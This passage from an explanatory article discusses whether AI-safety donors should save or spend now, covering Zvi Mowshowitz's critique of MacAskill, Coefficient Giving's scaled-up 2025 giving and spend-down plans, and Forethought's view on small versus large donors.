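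The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a harsher criticism, which readers quoted in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He thinks saved money would do little good, because by the time it has multiplied, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. A commenter thought Mowshowitz and MacAskill differ partly in what they expect if humanity survives. If a surviving world could still turn out much better or worse, later money might help improve the outcome, but it would do little if survival is most of what matters.

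### What funders are doing

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, is increasing its giving. It directs money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, his wife Cari Tuna and other donors. Berger, who runs it, reported in his annual letter that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a rate of giving that would eventually use up their fortune.

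Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) attributes the urgency partly to the view, now held by many experts, that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. It also reports finding more projects worth funding. Berger told Semafor that donors can pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate AI, and that regulators could later hire the people who had gained it. Money for such work would be much less useful once regulation had begun.

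Forethought acknowledges that small donors have less reason to wait than large ones. Someone with $10,000 can put all of it into the best project available today, while someone with $10 billion would soon be funding much weaker ones. Even Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important priorities.
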